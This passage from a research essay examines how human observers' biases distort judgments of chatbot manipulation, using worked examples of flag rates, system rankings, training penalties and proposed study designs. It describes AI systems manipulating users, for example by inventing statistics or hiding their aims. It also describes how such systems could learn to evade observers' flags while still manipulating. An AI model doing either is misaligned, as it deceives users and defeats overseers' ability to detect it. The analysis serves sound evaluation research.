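| Change in every impression | Legitimate conversations flagged | Manipulative conversations flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
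|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 138 | 265 | 52% |
| Raised by 0.5 | 247 | 168 | 415 | 41% |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 53 | 100 | 153 | 65% |

Observers who overrate influence catch 30 more manipulative conversations but also wrongly flag 120 more legitimate ones. Observers who underrate pressure are right more often when they flag something, but miss half the manipulation.

The 0.5 figure is arbitrary, and the real one could be much smaller. In censorship research, people whose self-other gap was one standard deviation above average were at most about 0.15 standard deviations more inclined to act against a message. If the bias raised impressions by only 0.15, observers would flag 307 conversations, and about 48% of those flags would be correct.

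Researchers can't detect a bias from the number of flagged conversations alone. Observers who flag 415 conversations may overestimate the chatbots' influence, or they may judge it correctly and hold chatbots to a stricter standard, flagging any influence above 0.5 instead of 1.0. Because both would produce the same flags, researchers need to ask observers how far the participant moved as well as whether the chatbot manipulated her.

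### Comparing two AI systems

A bias may not cancel out when developers compare systems. Suppose the same observers judge two systems, and system A manipulates people in 10% of its conversations and system B in 30%.

| | System A | System B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.00 |
| Flagged, no bias | 21% | 32% | 10.7 points | 1.50 |
| Flagged, impressions raised by 0.5 | 36% | 47% | 10.7 points | 1.29 |
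| Flagged, impressions lowered by 0.5 | 11% | 20% | 8.7 points | 1.79 |

The order survives because the flagged rate depends on the true rate in the same way for both systems:

flagged rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Subtracting one system's flagged rate from the other's gives

difference in flagged rates = difference in true rates × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

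As long as observers flag manipulative conversations more often than legitimate ones, the system that manipulates more will have the higher flagged rate. But the bias can change the size of the difference. In this example, the difference stays at 10.7 points when impressions rise by 0.5 only because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate happen to rise by the same amount.

The ratio between the two systems' measured rates is the least reliable figure. System B manipulates three times as often as system A, but observers flag it only 1.5 times as often, or 1.29 times with the upward bias, because false alarms add flags to both systems. Observers would flag 16% of the conversations of a system that never manipulated anyone, or 31% with the upward bias.

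#### When the order reverses

The ranking of two systems can reverse if the bias is stronger for one than for the other. Suppose system A makes crude appeals to fear while system B calmly presents invented statistics, and observers overrate influence only when they see obvious tactics. If this raises their impressions of system A's conversations by 0.5, they flag 36% of them, compared with 32% of system B's. System A then looks worse, although system B manipulates people three times as often. Any bias against system A above about 0.37 would reverse the ranking.

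Research on police interviews suggests that people judge obvious tactics more harshly. In *Beyond Common Sense and Human Experience*, Fallon and Snook (2019) studied how laypeople judged transcripts in which police pressured a witness. The laypeople recognised the problem with explicit coercion but were less clear about subtler forms. They tended to rate a transcript that used threats more negatively than one that used minimisation, in which the interviewer plays down how serious something is.

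They also rated minimisation as the most effective way to gather information, so they didn't simply condemn whatever they thought worked best. A bias towards obvious tactics may therefore affect verdicts without first affecting estimates of influence. However, getting information from a witness is different from changing her beliefs.

Obvious tactics may also make belief change easier to estimate. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the assistant used personal details to pursue a harmful goal. All four models did worst when the assistant used them to pursue a beneficial goal, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. If human observers show the same pattern, their errors will vary between systems in size as well as direction.

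A bias that depends on the participant can make equally manipulative systems appear to differ. Suppose two systems both manipulate people in 20% of conversations, but one has many users who write hesitantly and seem naive. If that raises observers' impressions of its conversations by 0.5, they will flag 41.5% of them, compared with 26.5% of the other system's. Researchers can prevent this by assigning participants to systems at random. Random assignment doesn't remove a bias that depends on tactics, because the tactics come from the system.

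Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to observers. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine automated methods, and seven different models came first on at least one. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. They also cite a 2026 study in which Zaman and colleagues tested six models in six settings and found that a model's tendency to manipulate in one setting did little to predict its tendency in another. A comparison between two systems may therefore hold only for the task researchers gave them, even if the observers are unbiased.

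### Using the verdicts in training

Developers could also use observers' verdicts as penalties in training, so that a system becomes less likely to produce the kinds of conversation that observers flag. A bias in those verdicts would then affect what the system learns.

Suppose the system earns 0.25 points for an honest, persuasive answer because users find it helpful, but loses 1 point if the answer is flagged. A noncommittal answer earns nothing, and nobody flags it. Without a bias, honest persuasion earns an average of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 points, so the system does better by attempting it. If observers' impressions are 0.5 too high, the average falls to 0.25 − 0.31 = −0.06, and the system does better by staying noncommittal. The woman in the opening case might then ask for evidence about closing the city centre and get a vague summary of both sides.

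The opposite bias could let manipulative answers gain points on average. If a manipulative answer earns 0.6 points before flags, the average after flag penalties is −0.09 when observers are unbiased. If their impressions are 0.5 too low, they flag only half of these answers, and the average rises to +0.10.

A bias towards flagging obvious tactics could do more damage, because the system can reduce its penalties without manipulating people less. It could drop threats and flattery but keep inventing statistics. The flagged rate would fall, and the developers might think the training had worked. If observers flag more answers when participants seem naive, the system could learn to give those people guarded, less useful answers.

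Developers could avoid part of the problem by asking each observer which of two conversations is more manipulative. A bias that makes every conversation seem more manipulative by the same amount cancels out in this comparison, so observers in the example would pick the manipulative conversation 86% of the time with or without it. If the bias affects only legitimate conversations that use crude tactics, that figure would fall to 76%.

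### A study that would separate the two errors

To find out which biases observers have, researchers would need to compare the observers' estimates with the participants' own, and both with the measured change. The following design would do this:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They return a week later, by which time they are less likely to remember the number.
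2. Researchers assign them at random to one of four chatbots. One argues weakly for the statement, one argues strongly with accurate evidence, one uses the same evidence but returns to the subject after every objection, and one talks about something unrelated.
3. Participants rate the statement again, recall their rating from the week before, and say how free they felt to disagree with the chatbot.
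4. Observers from the same pool of people read transcripts from all four groups. They estimate the participant's rating before and after the conversation, and how free she felt to disagree.
5. Observers say how far they themselves would have moved.
6. Observers decide whether the chatbot manipulated the participant.

The unrelated conversation serves as a control. The study by Shen and colleagues had none, since all its participants discussed the subject with an assistant. Participants in the unrelated group also recall their earlier ratings, which shows how far memory drifts in a week by itself. Researchers can use observers' estimates for that group to make the same subtraction for observers.

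The recall question should refer to "last week", to avoid the ambiguous wording of Douglas and Sutton's gun-control study.

Asking everyone for ratings on the same scale avoids both mismatched scales and the word "influenced", which people may understand differently for themselves and for others. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes an experiment in which students chose what it would mean to be biased after a roulette wheel had landed on red four times in a row. The options were thinking that black must come next and placing a large bet on black. The thought was chosen by 68% of students when the question was about themselves, but by only 42% when it was about somebody called Linda. A participant in a persuasion study could deny being influenced because she noticed no sign of it in her thoughts, while an observer says she was influenced because her answer changed.

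If observers come from the same pool as participants, researchers can check the observers' predictions about themselves. If participants moved an average of 12 points more than the unrelated group, observers would have moved about that much too. If observers predict an average of 3 points for themselves, they have underestimated how much they would be persuaded.

The study would have to be large. In Shen and colleagues' study, the changes in ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 410 people per group to measure the effect of a conversation to within 3 points at 95% confidence. With 50 per group, roughly the group size in Douglas and Sutton's fossil-fuel studies, the margin would be almost 9 points.

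#### What each view predicts

Suppose the strong, accurate argument has a measured effect of 12 points. The three views predict different results.

| View | Observers' estimates | Participants' estimates of their own change | Observers' predictions about themselves | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers overrate influence on others | Well above 12, and clearly above the measured effect even when the argument is weak | About 12 | About 12 | No prediction |
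| Observers are about right and the persuaded underrate themselves | About 12 | Well below 12, because they remember their first rating as closer to their second | Well below 12 | No prediction |
| Observers underrate pressure | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | They expect to resist repeated requests more than participants did | Observers think participants felt freer than participants report, especially after repeated requests |

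More than one view could be right. Observers might overestimate by 4 points while participants underestimate by 6, and both might still miss the pressure of repeated requests. If observers instead guess near the middle every time, their estimates will be too high for a weak argument and too low for a strong one. In a study with only one strength of argument, this habit would look like a general bias.

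Participants may understate how free they felt, so researchers could also use a test that doesn't rely on self-reports. They could stop some transcripts just before the participant's last reply and ask observers whether she will say she agrees. If observers underrate pressure, they will predict fewer agreements after repeated requests than actually occur.

To test the verdicts separately, researchers could randomly split observers into three equal groups. Before giving a verdict, one group would see the participant's actual ratings, another would see her answer about how free she felt, and the third would see neither. If overestimates of influence cause verdicts of manipulation, observers who see the actual ratings should give fewer such verdicts. If observers miss pressure, those who see the participant's answer should give more. If neither piece of information changes the verdicts, the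 errors may be real but have little effect on measured manipulation rates.

Giving an estimate first could change observers' verdicts by making them think about the size of the effect. Some observers should therefore give only a verdict, as they would in an ordinary annotation project.

### Possible corrections

#### Hiding the AI's aim

Researchers often prevent a bias by withholding the information that causes it. *Psychology: You Be the Judge*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly article about Pronin's work, gives the example of double-blind medical trials, in which doctors don't know whether a patient received the drug or a placebo. Observers could similarly read transcripts without knowing which system produced them or what its instructions were.

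There is a strong case for hiding the chatbot's aim from observers who estimate how much someone's views changed. They would then be in the same position as a participant who didn't know the chatbot had a goal, and couldn't infer a large effect from a sinister instruction. But they may guess the aim anyway, since Shen and colleagues' trained annotators easily distinguished assistants with hidden goals from those without them.

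Hiding the aim from observers removes important evidence for the verdict, since a concealed purpose can be part of what makes influence manipulative. Observers could therefore estimate the change first, then read the instructions and give a verdict. They shouldn't be able to revise the estimate once they have read the instructions.

#### Having observers hold the conversation first

Observers who have talked with the chatbot themselves might better understand its arguments and persistence. But Jones and Harris found that having students write an assigned speech made no systematic difference to how those students judged other writers.

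The experience could even make observers more confident that they are immune. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people admit to bias more readily in the abstract than in any specific instance. In one experiment, which Pronin describes, some students estimated their chances of events such as getting lung cancer or a good job, while others only imagined doing so. Those who made the estimates were less willing to admit that they might be biased, presumably because they could remember trying to be objective.

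An observer who finishes the conversation may likewise remember weighing each argument carefully and conclude that the conversation hardly affected her. To prevent this, researchers could record her ratings before and after it and show her the difference. Pronin cites research in which students predicted more accurately how long their work would take when researchers told them to think about their own past behaviour. A measured change in her own rating would give the observer similar evidence, though nobody seems to have tested whether it improves her estimates for other people.

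#### Teaching people about introspection

Describing a bias to people often isn't enough to make them acknowledge it in themselves. Bownds (2009), in the blog post *Our bias blind spot*, summarises experiments by Pronin and colleagues in which people showed a bias, read a description of it, and still denied that it had affected them.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tried teaching people why they can't see their own biases. Students took part in what they thought was a study of reading comprehension. Some read an article, supposedly from *Science*, about experiments in which people responded to influences they hadn't noticed. Others read an unrelated article. All of them then rated how susceptible they were to various biases compared with their classmates, in what they believed was a separate study.

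Students who had read the unrelated article rated themselves as less susceptible than their classmates. Those who had read about unnoticed influences didn't, and the difference between the two groups was significant. Pronin argues that a warning fails when people understand a bias but assume they would notice it affecting them, an assumption that the article on unnoticed influences addressed.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns only how people compare themselves with others. The students could have reached the same rating by thinking less of themselves or better of their classmates, and nobody checked whether either judgment was accurate. If observers already estimate influence on others correctly, the lesson might only help them question the thought "it would not have changed my mind". If they take it to mean that everyone is more suggestible than they seem, they could overestimate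 how much participants were influenced.

A lesson also might not change how much observers trust the participant's account. Pronin and Kugler had people think aloud about the validity of a test on which they had supposedly done badly. Observers who heard these thoughts and observers who didn't judged the test-takers equally biased, even though most listeners found the recordings genuine. Both groups relied on how harshly the test-taker had criticised the test. Adding the participant's private thoughts to a transcript may therefore change observers' estimates less than researchers hope.

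Researchers could also measure how strongly each observer shows the bias. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a scale for people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. Checking whether people with high scores flag more conversations would help, but excluding them wouldn't guarantee that the remaining observers are accurate.

#### Scoring estimates against known cases

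The most direct correction starts by having observers estimate the change in conversations where researchers have already measured it. If observers overestimate by 6 points on average, researchers can subtract 6 from their later estimates, or tell observers about the error and let them adjust. Feedback may be more useful than paying for accuracy, which didn't fix forecasters' predictions in Sommers and Bohns's research on consent.

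Subtracting the average error from a set of judgments corrects their average but does little to make each judgment more accurate. In the study by Shen and colleagues, removing Llama's average error of 2.8 points would reduce its root-mean-square error only from 21.9 to 21.7 points. Llama's errors also depended on whether the assistant had a harmful goal, so the same correction wouldn't suit every conversation.

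Known cases can correct a manipulation rate as well, if researchers have a set of conversations whose status they agree on. They count how often observers flag the manipulative and the legitimate ones, then rearrange the earlier formula:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With the upward bias of 0.5, observers flag 84.1% of the manipulative conversations and 30.9% of the legitimate ones, which is 41.5% of all conversations. From those two rates and the overall rate, the formula returns the true manipulation rate of 20%. If researchers instead used the hit and false-alarm rates of unbiased observers, they would get 48%.

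The correction needs many known cases. If researchers estimated the false-alarm rate from 100 legitimate conversations, chance variation in that rate alone would make the corrected figure uncertain by about 14 points either way. The known cases must also resemble the new ones. Error rates measured on conversations full of threats and flattery won't correct verdicts on a system that persuades people with calm, false claims.

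### What measured change cannot correct

Someone has to decide which of the known cases are manipulative, and participants' ratings aren't enough to decide this. Suppose two people each move 12 points towards closing the city centre, one because the chatbot described a real study of road injuries and the other because it invented one. An observer who estimates 12 points for both is exactly right about the size of the shifts, but those numbers give no reason to flag either conversation.

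Shen and colleagues recommend that safety work move from detecting tactics towards auditing how much a system changes beliefs. Such audits would show which systems have large effects and could correct observers who imagine effects that didn't occur. But a system that gave people only accurate evidence could do worse in the audit than one that told unconvincing lies.

Their taxonomy of manipulation relies on other facts, including whether the system concealed its purpose, exploited a weakness, or tailored its influence to the person. Researchers can check some of these facts against records. The system's instructions show the goal its developers gave it, and a fact-checker can look up the study it cited. Observers can be right or wrong about these facts, just as they can when estimating belief change. Whether a concealed purpose makes accurate advice manipulative depends on the standard researchers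 choose, which they would need to state before anyone labels the known cases.
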